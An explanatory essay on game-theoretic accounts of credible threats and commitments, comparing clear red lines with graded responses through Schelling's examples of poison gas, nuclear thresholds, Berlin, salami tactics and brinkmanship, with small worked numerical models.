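# Clear Lines and Graded Responses: What Makes Threats and Commitments Credible

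## What makes a threat believable

A threat is one party's declaration that it will harm another unless the other does as it wishes. States threaten war, unions threaten strikes, and cities threaten drivers with parking fines. Some threats are all-or-nothing, with a fixed penalty for crossing a stated line. Others are graded, with a penalty that grows with the offence. The phrase "red line", long common in diplomacy, suggests the all-or-nothing kind, and since 2023 governments and companies have also applied it to limits on AI. Which kind of threat people find easier to believe is an old question in bargaining theory, and it can be stated precisely with a small game.

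The threatener is the party that makes a threat, and the target is the party it wants to influence. Deterrence uses a threat to stop the target from doing something, while compellence uses one to make the target act or undo what it has already done. Slantchev (2014), in the university lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, says the two differ largely in timing. During the Cold War the United States could announce that it would fight for Western Europe and then wait, for decades if necessary. A demand that another state dismantle a weapons programme needs a deadline, because without one the target can stall indefinitely without ever refusing.

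Threats are tempting partly because they burden their maker only when they fail and have to be carried out. When a promise succeeds, its maker has to deliver what was promised.

Much of the theory comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling, who distinguished threats from warnings in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat in the strict sense, because when the moment comes he would much rather not. Warnings raise few problems of belief once the facts are clear, but threats are harder to make believable because the threatener would prefer not to carry them out.

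### A game in two steps

In Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the text of a 1959 lecture, the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the result or punish. Placed in order, these choices form a two-step game.

The target moves first. If it complies, nothing changes and its score is zero. If it defies the threat, it gains *g*, and the threatener then decides whether to respond. Responding harms the target by *h* and the threatener by *c*. Backing down harms the threatener by *r*, which covers lost face, a weaker hand in the next dispute and any penalty it arranged for itself in advance. Any damage the offence did to the threatener is already done by then, so it doesn't affect the decision.

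A threat's credibility, *p*, is the probability, in the target's eyes, that the threatener will respond to defiance. The target expects *g* − *p* × *h* if it defies the threat and zero if it complies, so the threat deters when *p* > *g*/*h*.

Suppose the target's gain from defiance, *g*, is 4 and the penalty, *h*, is 10. The threat deters only if the target puts the chance of a response, *p*, above 0.4. If the target puts it at 0.3, the expected penalty is 3, and defiance still leaves the target better off by 1. At 0.5, the expected penalty is 5, and the target loses 1 by defying.

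Schelling derived the same rule in different units. He set the value of unpunished defiance at 1 and of punished defiance at −*X*, and found that the probability of punishment must exceed 1/(1 + *X*) for the threat to deter. In the example, the target's payoff from defiance is +4 if unpunished and −6 if punished. Dividing both by 4 converts them to Schelling's units and makes *X* 1.5, so the threshold is again 1/2.5, or 0.4.

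This assumes that a target that complies is safe. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, stressed that the pain has to look contingent on the target's behaviour, so a threat needs a matching assurance, even if only an implicit one. If the target thinks it will suffer the harm with probability *q* even when it complies, only the difference between *p* and *q* deters it, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *h* > *g*. With *q* at 0.1, the required *p* rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Once *q* reaches 0.6, even a penalty that is certain to follow defiance isn't enough. In the nuclear case, a country may be so well placed to launch a surprise attack that its opponent expects to be attacked even if it complies, and so strikes first.

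A threatener will respond if it would lose more by backing down than by responding, that is, if *r* > *c*. If *c* is 6 and *r* is 4, it loses 2 less by backing down, so the threat is empty. Raising *r* by too little is worse than useless. Schelling worked through a game in which a player needed to face a penalty of more than 2 for breaking its word, and pointed out that a smaller self-imposed penalty would be a pure loss. In another of his games, one player needs a penalty of at least 3 to make its threat credible and the other needs at least 4. If the only available penalty is between 3 and 4, only the first can make a credible threat, because the penalty is too small to keep the second from backing down.

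A threat can be believable even if carrying it out hurts the threatener more than the target, because neither condition compares *c* with *h*. Schelling and Slantchev both reject the common assumption that it must hurt the target more. If *c* rises to 12, above *h*, and *r* rises to 13, the threatener still responds, and a target who knows this still complies. In Schelling's example, a driver threatens to smash an old car with a new one, and whether the threat works depends on whether the other driver believes him.

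### Where belief comes from

If the target knew *r* and *c* exactly, *p* would be either one or zero. In practice, the target has to guess. Say it knows that *c* is 6 but thinks *r* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. Half of that range lies above 6, so *p* is 0.5 and the threat deters. If the target instead thinks *r* can't be more than 9, only a third of the range lies above 6, so *p* is about 0.33 and the target goes ahead.

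A threat can therefore be sincere and still fail. Suppose the threatener's true *r* is 8 and the target has capped its guess at 9. The target defies the threat, the threatener responds as it said it would, and the target ends at −6 while the threatener loses 6. Both would have been better off if the target had believed the truth. The opposite case is a successful bluff, where the true *r* is 4 but the target thinks a response is likely enough that it doesn't defy the threat.

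Resolve is the willingness to bear costs rather than give way, so for a resolute threatener *r* is high compared with *c*. The target can't observe resolve directly. Reputation is what others infer about a party's future conduct from its past conduct. The target can use it as evidence in estimating *p*, and the threatener stands to lose it by backing down, which makes it part of *r*. A threatener may even have a reputation to protect with the target itself, if the two will meet again and carrying out the threat now would prevent trouble later.

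Military capability mostly affects *h*, which is rarely the source of doubt. In *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling observed that nobody seemed to doubt that American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France, even though the same army backed both commitments. In his account, some threats are persuasive without being stated, some have to be made persuasive, and some are bound to look like bluffs.

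### Why a failed threat loses its purpose

The reasoning behind the doubt about France applies to every threat that would hurt both sides if carried out. The threatener wants to prevent an act. If the target goes ahead anyway, the threat has failed, and responding will not undo the act. Taken by itself, responding brings only the cost *c*. In Schelling's domestic example, if someone threatens to blow up both himself and you unless you close the window, you know he won't do it unless he has somehow left himself no choice.

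Game theorists use a formal test called subgame perfection to judge whether a threat is believable. A plan passes if each player would still want to follow it at every point the game could reach, including points the players hope never to reach. Theorists apply the test by backward induction, working out what the player would choose at the last decision and then stepping back to the decision before it.

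If *c* is 6 and *r* is only 2, the threatener would back down at the last step, because doing so leaves it better off by 4. The target anticipates this, so it expects no penalty and takes its gain. The threatener could announce that it will respond no matter what. If the target believed the announcement, it would comply, the threatener would never have to act, and neither side would have a reason to change course. The threat "comply, because otherwise I'll respond" is therefore consistent with the target's compliance, but it still fails the test because it relies on a choice the threatener would not make if the target refused to comply.

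The same procedure can also show that a threat is credible. Slantchev works through a simplified Cuban missile crisis in which the United States sets up a blockade, the Soviet Union decides whether to run it, and the United States then decides whether to fight. He assumes that for Washington, failing to react to an open challenge would be worse than fighting (*r* > *c*). The United States would therefore fight, and the Soviet Union, expecting this, keeps its ships away. The result depends entirely on the assumption about backing down, and the exercise is no evidence that this assumption held in 1962.

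The threatener therefore has to give itself, beforehand, a reason to do later what it would otherwise not want to do. Such a step is called a commitment, an action that either makes it impossible for a party to go back on what it has said or leaves it worse off if it does. In the game, a commitment either removes the option of backing down or raises *r* until it exceeds *c*. The target also has to know about the commitment, or *p* doesn't change. Schelling noted that once the target has crossed the line, both parties would like to find a way to undo the commitment, because both lose if the threatener carries out the threat.

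### Trigger, response and probability

So far the game has had one offence and one penalty. Real threats have more parts, and people who argue about "clear" and "flexible" threats often have different parts in mind.

The trigger is the act that the threat forbids. It can be a single point on a scale, or each further step along the scale can bring further consequences. The response is what the threatener does when the act occurs, and it can be a fixed penalty or one that increases with the offence. The probability of a response can also vary. A threatener can aim to make the response certain from the first infringement, or let the risk grow as the target goes further.

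A threat can combine a clear trigger with a flexible response, as parking rules show. If a sign allows two hours, a driver is in breach at two hours and one minute. But the city may charge a modest fine for the first hour over, a larger one for the next, and tow the car after a day. It may also let the warden give a first offender a written caution. The probability of a response is separate from both. If a warden comes past every few hours, the chance of a ticket grows with the length of the overstay, whereas a camera could make a ticket nearly certain from the first minute.

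A graded response is also different from a vague one. A garage that charges by the minute from entry has no line, but drivers can work out the bill in advance. A sign that forbids "excessive" parking is vague because drivers can't know where the line is.

Because *p* and *h* are multiplied together, a change in one can make up for a change in the other. To a target that goes by averages, a certain penalty of 5 is the same as an even chance of a penalty of 10. Schelling's example is a man who wishes he had tear gas but has only a grenade. He can, in effect, make the grenade smaller by threatening only some chance that it will go off. That deliberate chance is separate from the target's doubt about whether he means it, but the target has to consider both. If he threatens an even chance of an explosion and the target is 80 per cent sure that he means it, then *p* is 0.4. With *h* at 10 and *g*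 at 4, the expected penalty only equals *g*, which is just short of enough.

Increasing *h* helps a threatener only if *p* doesn't collapse as a result. Raising *h* from 10 to 1,000 lowers the required *p* from 0.4 to 0.004. Schelling thought no threat was too large to deter unless it was so large that people stopped believing it. His example was also about parking. A long and expensive prison term for overtime parking would merely be more than the city needed, unless drivers found the penalty too awful to be real and ignored it.

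A discrete threat has one trigger point and one fixed response. In a graded threat, the response or the risk of disaster rises with the size of the offence. A red line is a declared limit with a stated or implied penalty for crossing it. If the penalty is only implied, the declaration specifies the trigger but leaves open what the response will be and how likely it is.

In "An Essay on Bargaining" (1956), reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling recommended both clear lines and graded responses as ways to make threats credible. He wrote that a threatener should leave "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion" in carrying out the threat, and should define both the forbidden act and the penalty precisely, with arbitrary elements if necessary. A page later, he warned against defining an offence by some critical amount when the offence comes in steps, and recommended small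 penalties for small steps instead.

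## Why clear lines can be easier to commit to

Schelling concluded that commitments usually have to be qualitative rather than quantitative. Suppose a union announces that it will strike over any offer below $2.0714 an hour. He doubted that anyone could commit firmly to such a figure, because the other side can always ask why not $2.0244, and the union has no good answer when both figures look arbitrary. It would find $2.00 easier to hold to because round numbers stand out. It could also demand that wages keep up with the cost of living, even if that formula gives $2.0714. Settling for less would then mean giving up a principle as well as a few cents.

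A line at $2.0714 is precise, and anyone can check whether an offer reaches it, but it is still hard to defend. So precision alone doesn't make a line credible. Observers must be able to tell when the target has crossed it, and there must be a reason to stop there rather than a little further on.

### Agreeing that the target crossed the line

When a threat fails to deter, vague terms give both sides an easy way out, because they can agree that the offence didn't count. This is why Schelling objected to discretion. The target can see in advance that the threatener might take this way out, which makes the threat less credible from the start.

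He also suggested that a negotiator facing a committed opponent try to muddle the commitment, for instance by showing that "productivity" is ambiguous or that "proportionate contributions" has several meanings. The opponent's supporters then can't tell whether he has kept his word, so he loses less by giving way. When a threatener leaves its own trigger vague, the target doesn't have to create this ambiguity.

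The argument matters most when the threatener keeps its word to protect its reputation. Schelling (1956) pointed out in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a party can pledge its reputation only if the public learns both what it first demanded and what it finally accepted.

A commitment is also less credible when the response is vague. In 1950 the Economic Cooperation Administration, the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe, said it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. But it hadn't settled how much each country would otherwise get, and it would decide this by judgment rather than by formula. Schelling considered the plan implausible because nobody could have told afterwards whether a grant had been reduced.

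A calculation with invented numbers, not taken from Schelling, shows how much agreement among observers can matter. In the two-step game, the threatener responds if *r*, its loss from backing down, is greater than *c*, its loss from responding. Let *c* be 6. Suppose that backing down brings a loss *R* of 10 if observers agree that the target crossed the line, and no loss if they don't, because the threatener can then claim that nothing happened. If the probability that they agree is *a*, the expected loss from backing down is *r* = *a* × *R*.

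With a clear line, *a* might be 0.9. The threatener then loses 9 on average by backing down and 6 by carrying out the threat, so it follows through. With a vague line, *a* might be 0.5. The threatener then loses only 5 on average by backing down, so it lets the offence pass. Its army and its concern for its reputation are the same in both cases. A target that knows these numbers will comply in the first case (if the penalty outweighs its gain) and go ahead in the second.

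The break-even point is an *a* of 0.6. Below that, the threatener would need a larger *R*, which at an *a* of 0.5 means one above 12. The break-even point is higher if punishing a disputed offence makes the threatener look like the aggressor. Suppose this adds 4 to the cost of responding whenever observers don't agree that the target crossed the line. With *a* at 0.9, responding costs 6.4 on average, still well below the 9 for backing down. With *a* at 0.5, it costs 8, against 5 for backing down. The new break-even point is about 0.71.

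A vague threat can still deter serious offences. In practice *a* probably rises with the size of the offence, perhaps from 0.2 for a brief intrusion to 0.9 for an invasion, and the threatener would still respond to the invasion. But the threat can't deter anything smaller than the offence at which *a* reaches 0.6. In effect it has a line that nobody has announced, so the target might stay well back from it or cross it by mistake. Experimenters have studied how people behave when a threshold is uncertain.

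Berlin gives a rough historical comparison. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling described West Berlin as a tightly defined piece of ground with Western troops on it. The United States couldn't plausibly have claimed that an attack there was something else. Its commitment to the city as a whole was weaker, or at least ambiguous. When the Wall went up in 1961, Western governments could and did read their obligations as not requiring force. Schelling thought the Soviets had probably expected this. But the West had troops in only one half of the city, so the clarity of the commitment wasn't the only difference.

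A threatener may have to forbid something other than what it cares about so that observers can agree on whether a violation occurred. Nobody can see an intention, so the threat has to apply to acts, including some that do no harm in themselves. Schelling's examples are penalties for carrying weapons, where the real worry is their use, and for being close to a crime. An employer who can't watch every worker might similarly treat a specified loss of stock as evidence of theft. Schelling thought a precise threat might need such "arbitrary elements". But a ban on carrying weapons also catches people who would never have used them.

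### A place to stop

The parties may move a line even if everyone can see it. In most bargaining, both sides would accept any of a range of outcomes rather than have no deal, and each knows that the other could give a little more. That makes it hard to explain why anyone ever stops conceding. Schelling argued that a person stands firm where he expects the other to expect him to. Both sides therefore look for a focal point, an option that stands out enough for each to expect the other to settle on it. Someone who stops there can at least argue that there is no other obvious place to stop.

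He gave the example of a negotiator who has been demanding 60 per cent. The negotiator can hold at 50, but if he comes down to 49, the other side will assume that he will keep conceding, because 50 was the last obvious stopping place. Similarly, retreating troops can fall back to a river without everyone expecting them to retreat further.

Schelling tested this with questionnaires. In one problem, two players acting as military commanders had to choose the same boundary on a map without communicating. Most players drew it along the river. The 15 who didn't drew 14 different lines, and only one of their 56 possible pairings matched. This is good evidence that people can find the same line when they need to, but it can't show that they would hold to it in a fight, since the players weren't in a real conflict.

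His main wartime example was poison gas, which neither side used on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War. All the European participants had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed it. But according to the extracts from *Arms and Influence* in Isegoria's 2026 blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling didn't think the treaty explained the restraint. The treaty gave both sides a rule they could keep if they chose, and the threat to reply in kind enforced it.

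"No gas" was the rule that both sides could guess. They might instead have allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning, and some of these limits might have affected them more equally. But "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and in what circumstances, and the enemies had little chance to negotiate the answers. Each had to guess which rule the other would keep, and one wrong guess might have ended all restraint.

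A "no gas" rule is also harder to weaken by argument, because the first gas shell clearly breaks it. If the rule allowed gas in defence, an army that counter-attacked to recover lost ground could say it was defending itself, and so could one that attacked first because it expected an attack. Each step would look much like the one before it, so the other side would find it hard to say which one broke the rule.

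The gas case doesn't prove that the focal point kept armies from using gas. An anonymous commenter on Isegoria suggests that commanders didn't much want gas because it depended on the weather, was dangerous to store near the front, and was less reliably useful than an ordinary explosive shell. The comment is no authority on the history, but the objection is fair. If gas gained an army little, a much less conspicuous limit might have held too.

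### The nuclear line

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because their military value was never in doubt. By 1960 the United States had nuclear weapons small enough for ground troops to use locally, and some people argued that these were just another form of artillery. Schelling agreed that physical differences no longer divided the two much, but he thought it was a mistake to look for the dividing line in physical differences.

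He compared such limits to borders. The land a hundred miles north of the border between Iran and the Soviet Union was much like the land a hundred miles south of it. But an army that crossed that border would have changed the war, because there was no other obvious place inside the Soviet Union where both sides could expect it to stop. These limits are conventions, and they have force because each side expects the other to recognise them. When people asked why nobody proposed a ban on bows and arrows, which also kill and maim, he answered that there was a tradition of using bows and arrows and a tradition of not using nuclear weapons.

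Any intermediate limit has the same problem as $2.0714. In a passage that Isegoria reproduces, Schelling asked why, if ten nuclear weapons are acceptable, eleven, twenty or a hundred would not be. If an army may use one on a uniquely important bridge, there will soon be another target almost as compelling. Limits on size are also hard to hold, because the available weapons came in a nearly continuous range of sizes.

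Schelling proposed a contest to illustrate this. The players sit apart, and each writes down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons. They may limit the size of the weapons, the targets, the rate of use, who may use them or anything else. They win a prize only if they all write the same thing. Schelling predicted that people who chose simple, all-or-nothing limits would match other players and that hardly anyone else would. He cautioned that the contest wouldn't prove which limits could survive a war, and he reported no results from it.

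Some people thought the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons was "sentimental folly". In the extracts on Isegoria, he replies that even they would catch their breath when the first nuclear weapon was used in war, for reasons that the size of the explosion couldn't explain. If everyone expects a war to become more dangerous once somebody uses a nuclear weapon, leaders have a reason to hold back, whether or not the expectation has any physical basis.

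A convention of this sort can also weaken. Schelling noted that a government wanting more freedom to use nuclear weapons could blur the distinction between nuclear and conventional explosives by using nuclear ones to move earth on construction projects. A government wanting to keep the distinction could negotiate a ban on tests. Using nuclear weapons once in a limited war would do far more damage, because it would largely discredit the line for every later war. Either side can therefore destroy a convention that benefits both. Non-use since 1945 has strengthened the convention, but what we can infer about credibility from that record is a separate question.

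### Objections to clear lines

The most obvious objection to a clear line is that it permits everything just below it. The Korean War had firm limits, including no nuclear weapons and no American bombing across the Yalu River into China. Within those limits, the fighting was as dense as in the world wars, according to the extracts on Isegoria. A target may also approach a line in steps too small to provoke a response, a method known as salami tactics.

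A threatener can reduce the problem by placing the trigger well short of the harm, as a ban on carrying weapons does. A vague threat does not necessarily avoid the problem. In the example above, the threatener tolerated every offence if the probability that observers would agree was below 0.6. The target was still free to act up to some limit, as it would have been under a clear line, but it knew less about where that limit was. That uncertainty might make a nervous target more careful, but it also gives a bold one more excuses.

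An arbitrary line may also not seem worth defending. Schelling conceded that no country is likely to start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. Below some threshold the commitment doesn't operate, and that threshold is usually unclear even when the line on the map is sharp. Everyone may agree that the soldiers crossed the border, so that *a* is 1, but if the threatener loses 1 by ignoring them and 6 by responding, it will ignore them.

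For large crossings he had a good answer, which is that holding a line can matter more than holding the territory behind it. If the United States let the Soviet Union take California, it would have no way of convincing anyone that it would fight at the Mississippi. Being a river makes the Mississippi only slightly more plausible than other lines in that part of the country. So even if people in the East didn't care about California, the United States would have to defend it as the last place where others would still expect the country to stop retreating.

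That answer doesn't work for the drunken soldiers, since nobody concludes from them that the whole country is open to invasion. For small violations, Schelling suggested getting a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable, which he compared to placing a booby trap at random when one can't afford a reliable tripwire. This may well be good advice, but it replaces a certain response with a chance of one, and so gives up much of what made the clear line attractive.

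A threatener can also draw its line in the wrong place. In 1950 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, described in a speech a defence perimeter in Asia that left out South Korea. North Korea invaded later that year, and the United States went to war over a country outside that perimeter. Schelling knew of no decisive evidence that the speech had influenced the decision to invade. Acheson had also mentioned obligations to the United Nations that would cover a country like South Korea. Even so, the two statements together were harder to interpret than a plain commitment would have been, and anyone who took the perimeter literally would have wrongly predicted the American response.

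Quemoy, an island held by the Chinese Nationalists, shows the opposite mistake. The United States had committed itself to defending Formosa (now usually called Taiwan) and left Quemoy as what Schelling called "a ragged edge". By 1958 Washington felt unable to abandon the island under pressure, although it might have preferred that the Communists had taken it in 1949. Washington couldn't simply announce that it had changed its mind because, as Schelling observed, a commitment that words could undo would have been worthless to begin with. The firmness that makes a clear line useful is therefore a liability if the line is badly placed.

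A focal point is where people expect each other to stop, which may not be where either side wants to stop. Schelling accepted that the only limit both sides can identify may favour one of them, or inconvenience both for no good reason. A threatener can try to influence which limits seem obvious by choosing the terms and precedents under discussion. But if there is no conspicuous limit near what it wants to protect, it has to accept a believable line in the wrong place or draw one where it wants that is more open to haggling.

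The last difficulty is that a clear line can make matters worse once someone crosses it. If everyone believes that a single nuclear explosion will end all restraint, the belief discourages the first use but makes the aftermath worse if deterrence fails. In the passages on Isegoria, Schelling warned that expecting rapid escalation could make it more likely. He also discussed the 1962 proposal by Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, that the two sides might spare each other's cities even in a major nuclear war. McNamara rejected the idea that a war had to be either small and restrained or unlimited in its destruction. His alternative still relied on a difference in kind, between cities and military targets. One can therefore defend a fallback line and still argue for conspicuous lines, though advertising the fallback may make the main line look less final.

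### Rules, standards and personal resolutions

Lawyers have long debated a similar choice, between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because it defines the offence in advance. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a court has to decide afterwards what was reasonable. Rules are easier to apply and leave officials less room for favouritism or second thoughts. But they fit individual cases badly, since a careful driver doing 56 on an empty road breaks the limit and a reckless one doing 54 in fog does not.

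A threatener faces the same trade-off, but usually without a court. A judge normally has no stake in whether the driver pays the fine, and a legal system can settle the meaning of a vague standard through a series of decisions. A state that threatens another usually decides for itself whether an offence took place, and it may badly want to find that none did. Discretion therefore damages its credibility more than a court's. Clear wording has limits in both settings, and Schelling noted that even the most carefully drafted statutes and contracts contain areas of doubt.

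People also set clear lines for themselves. Someone who resolves to drink moderately has to decide each evening what "moderately" means, while wanting a drink. A limit of two glasses is more precise, but a third glass is not very different from a second. "No alcohol" leaves less to argue about, for roughly the same reason that "no gas" did. "Only at weekends" is another possible stopping place, since it also follows a division that everyone recognises. But "no alcohol" shares the weaknesses of a red line. It forbids a harmless toast at a wedding, and a person who has broken it once may find it harder to believe in the next day.

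## Why graded threats can be easier to carry out

A government can threaten to end its aid to another country if the recipient misuses it. Ending the aid would hurt both sides, so the recipient may not believe the donor would do so over one diverted shipment. Schelling thought the donor would do better to answer each small misuse with a small cut, never large enough to leave the recipient helpless or cause a diplomatic breach. If the recipient doubts even this smaller threat, a few cuts may convince it without doing much damage.

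Graded threats can be easier to carry out partly because small penalties harm the threatener less. Suppose a donor loses 1 in reputation (*r*) if it ignores a misuse of aid. Penalizing the misuse also harms the donor (*c*), by 6 if it ends all aid and by 0.5 if it trims the aid. A threatener responds only if *r* is greater than *c*, so this donor will trim the aid but won't end it.

When a threat covers a series of offences, the threatener also has an obvious motive to punish the first one as a lesson, because most of the offences are still to come. By contrast, once an all-or-nothing threat has failed, there is nothing left to deter. Schelling saw a similar principle in loans repaid in instalments and in college courses with frequent examinations, where a student's failure doesn't depend on one grading decision at the end.

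Some offences, such as kicking a dog, can't be committed by degrees. But a man has to walk up to the dog before he can kick it, so Schelling suggested threatening him with a modest punishment for each step he takes towards it, even though nobody objects to the steps themselves.

The punishment can also grow with time. Tenants may not believe a landlord who threatens to throw them out by force, but they may well leave if he shuts off the water and electricity. He takes the decisive step at the start, when it does little harm, and the tenants then decide how bad things get by how long they stay. Schelling thought this kind of pressure got Charles de Gaulle's troops out of a province of northern Italy in June 1945, after they had announced that they would treat any attempt by their allies to dislodge them as a hostile act.

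This is why Schelling warned against defining an offence by some critical amount. If what matters is the total of many steps, it may be impossible to say clearly enough which step is intolerable. The target can also use the same technique. If retaliation comes "only in the large economy size", as Schelling put it, the target can divide its offence into pieces too small to trigger it.

### Taking a large prize in slices

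Dividing an offence in this way is called salami tactics. The name dates to at least the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his domestic rivals by getting them to abandon ever larger parts of their party, like slices of salami. The article *Salami Tactics* defines the method as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis to gain influence without provoking major retaliation.

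A fait accompli is a gain that one side seizes before the other can respond. It shifts the risk of starting a fight from the challenger (the target of the deterrent threat) to the defender, which now has to start one to get back what the challenger took.

Slantchev imagines the Soviet Union taking West Berlin gradually. It sends military advisers to East Germany, then tank brigades to help train the East German forces. Clashes break out along the edge of West Berlin, and a Red Army division arrives to keep things calm. The Soviets then close the route to the city, claiming that the clashes threatened their sovereignty, and the East Germans offer to supply West Berlin instead. No step is plainly an invasion, but by the end the Soviets control the city.

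An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose a territory is worth 10 units to its defender, and resisting would do the defender 8 units of harm but save everything it still holds. If the challenger tried to take the whole territory at once, the defender would resist, because 8 units of harm is better than losing 10. So the challenger takes the territory in ten slices worth 1 unit each. If the defender considers only the current slice each time, it will never accept 8 units of harm to save 1, and it will end up losing all 10.

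A far-sighted defender compares the 8 it would lose by resisting with everything it expects to lose by giving way. If it is sure that the challenger will carry on to the end, resisting at the first slice saves 10 and resisting at the second saves 9, so either is worthwhile. Resisting at the third slice saves only 8, which leaves the defender no better off. From the fourth slice on, resisting loses more than it saves, so the defender has to resist before then if it is going to resist.

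Even against this defender, a challenger may gain one slice. If it knows that the defender would resist at the second slice, it can take the first and stop. A defender that expects no further losses has no reason to give up 8 to protect a slice worth 1.

The decision therefore depends on what the defender thinks the challenger wants. Suppose it thinks the challenger is equally likely to want everything or only three slices. At the first slice, the defender expects to lose 6.5 if it never resists (half of 10 plus half of 3). That is less than the 8 it would lose by resisting, so it lets the slice go. Its expected loss is 5.5 at the second slice and 4.5 at the third, so it lets those go too. When the challenger takes a fourth slice, the defender knows that it wants everything, but by then only 7 is left to lose, which is still less than 8. The defender would have resisted at the start only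 if it had put the chance that the challenger wanted everything above about 71 per cent.

Similarly, in the *Salami Tactics* model, the defender accepts a loss if the harm from retaliating would outweigh the present and future influence it expects to save. Challengers therefore have good reason to make their ambitions look small. Hitler justified annexing Austria by appealing to national self-determination, a principle that many people accepted. A government can also claim that a patrol entered a restricted area by mistake, or that private citizens acted on their own. But the article also gives reasons why rivals tend to overestimate each other's ambitions, so a defender may fight even when the challenger would have taken nothing more.

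A graded response makes this guess less important. Suppose the defender applies a sanction once for each slice, and each time the defender loses 0.5 and the challenger loses 1.5. If a slice is worth 1 to the challenger, it has a net loss of 0.5 every time it takes one, whether it wants three slices or ten. The defender still has to prefer responding to doing nothing, but that is much easier when responding means losing 0.5 than when it means losing 8.

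The defender could instead try to make small encroachments impossible. According to Slantchev, this was one reason the United States stationed troops in Western Europe. The Soviets could have overcome them only with an attack so large that it would be unmistakable.

### Massive retaliation and flexible response

American strategists argued over this problem in the 1950s. The Eisenhower administration relied heavily on the threat of massive retaliation, under which it might answer even a local Communist attack with nuclear strikes. Critics doubted that the United States would risk its own cities over a small loss. They wanted it to be able to fight at several levels, so it could meet a limited attack with a limited defence. The Kennedy administration adopted this approach, which became known as flexible response.

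In 1960, Schelling described another drawback of massive retaliation. An enemy that expects all-out retaliation for any offence, but decides to go ahead anyway, has every incentive to begin with an all-out attack.

Kilgour and Zagare (2007), in *Explaining Limited Conflicts*, analysed the dispute using a game with two levels of fighting. A challenger can keep the status quo or make a demand. The defender can then concede, resist on a limited scale or escalate. If the defender doesn't concede, the challenger decides whether to escalate. If it does, a defender that chose limited resistance can then escalate too. Both sides prefer the status quo to a limited war, and a limited war to an all-out one.

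A defender might be willing to fight an all-out war if the challenger escalated, but prefer conceding a demand to fighting a limited war over it. Kilgour and Zagare suggest that such a defender may be relying on massive retaliation. If the challenger would fight an all-out war rather than back down, the defender will concede, because both ways of resisting are worse for it. Escalating at once would lead to all-out war. Resisting on a limited scale would lead to a limited war, since the challenger knows that the defender would match any escalation and so won't escalate. The challenger expects the defender to concede, so it makes its demand.

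If only one preference changes, so that the defender would rather fight a limited war than concede, the defender will resist a demand. The challenger likes a limited war less than the status quo, so it makes no demand. Against a challenger this determined, the defender needs believable threats at both levels. If it were unwilling to fight at the higher level, the challenger would answer limited resistance by escalating, and the defender would give way.

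Schelling also recognised, however, that being ready to fight a limited war can weaken the threat of all-out war, because it gives the threatener a less destructive option when the time comes to act. An enemy that could bear a limited war but not a nuclear one may find that readiness reassuring.

### Leaving something to chance

Sometimes a threatener has no small penalty to use. Suppose its only weapon is a war in which each side would lose 100. The target would gain 4 by defying the threat, and the threatener would lose 6 by backing down. Nobody should believe a threat of certain war, because the threatener would lose far more by fighting than by backing down. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, applies this reasoning to nuclear weapons. Unless its existence were at stake, no state would deliberately launch a strategic nuclear strike on an opponent that could strike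 back, because that would be close to suicide.

But suppose the threatener can take a step that carries a 5 per cent risk of war, so that each side loses 5 on average. The threatener would rather take the step than lose 6, and the target would rather comply than gain 4 with an average loss of 5. The threat now works, although neither side would ever choose the war.

The risk has to be between 4 and 6 per cent, because a lower risk wouldn't deter the target and the threatener wouldn't accept a higher one. If the threatener stood to lose only 3 by backing down, it wouldn't accept a risk large enough to deter the target. So when war would be equally bad for both sides, this method works only if the threatener would lose more by backing down than the target would gain by defiance.

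Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance", and he insisted that the chance must lie partly outside the threatener's control. If the threatener says only that it will decide later whether to go to war, it can still back down, and the target can guess that it will. In his example, a man in a boat wants his companion to row. The companion won't believe a threat to tip the boat over and drown them both, but he will be more impressed if the man starts rocking it.

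In a crisis between states, the risk comes from false alarms, panic, mechanical failures and misread intentions, which are more dangerous when forces are on alert. Schelling added that even an orderly government can't fully predict its own decisions, which may depend on who is present and which studies are finished.

He therefore thought that limited war worked partly by creating a risk of a bigger one. On this view, Western forces in Europe could help deter a Soviet attack even if they were likely to lose the fighting. He compared these forces to a series of trip wires, each connected to a chance mechanism. The daily risk of all-out war rose as the enemy moved from one wire to the next.

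Schelling defined brinkmanship as deliberately creating a shared risk of war that one doesn't completely control. He pictured the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the bottom, rather than the usual cliff edge where a person can stand firmly and decide whether to jump. Someone who walks down the slope may slip despite his best efforts and drag down the person roped to him.

This kind of threat also leaves the threatener with a better option if deterrence fails. If the target goes ahead, a threatener that promised certain war must either start one or break its word, while one that promised a one-in-twenty chance of war can carry out its threat in full and still have a 95% chance of avoiding it. If war is avoided, the target can't conclude that the danger was unreal, just as someone who survives a round of Russian roulette can't conclude that the game is safe.

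Kilgour and Zagare object that theorists never specified how events would get out of control, and that American and Soviet leaders were extremely cautious in the worst crises of the Cold War. Their caution is ambiguous evidence, because the threat relies on leaders fearing a loss of control, and that fear would also have made them cautious. But it does count against the idea that leaders readily raise the risk of war as a bargaining tactic.

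### Limited retaliation

A threatener can also do real damage in limited amounts. Schelling's examples range from sinking ships and blockading ports to destroying one Russian city a day until Soviet troops left a country they had invaded. Robert Powell's 1990 book *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* treats limited retaliation and brinkmanship as separate strategies. Brinkmanship depends on the risk of a disaster that neither side would choose, so it needs some loss of control. Leaders using limited retaliation can stay in full control and inflict the damage deliberately, and the target gives way because it expects more.

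Limited retaliation needs a penalty that comes in small units and a threatener who is willing to suffer similar damage in return. Brinkmanship can work with a single indivisible disaster, as long as the threatener can create a small enough chance of it.

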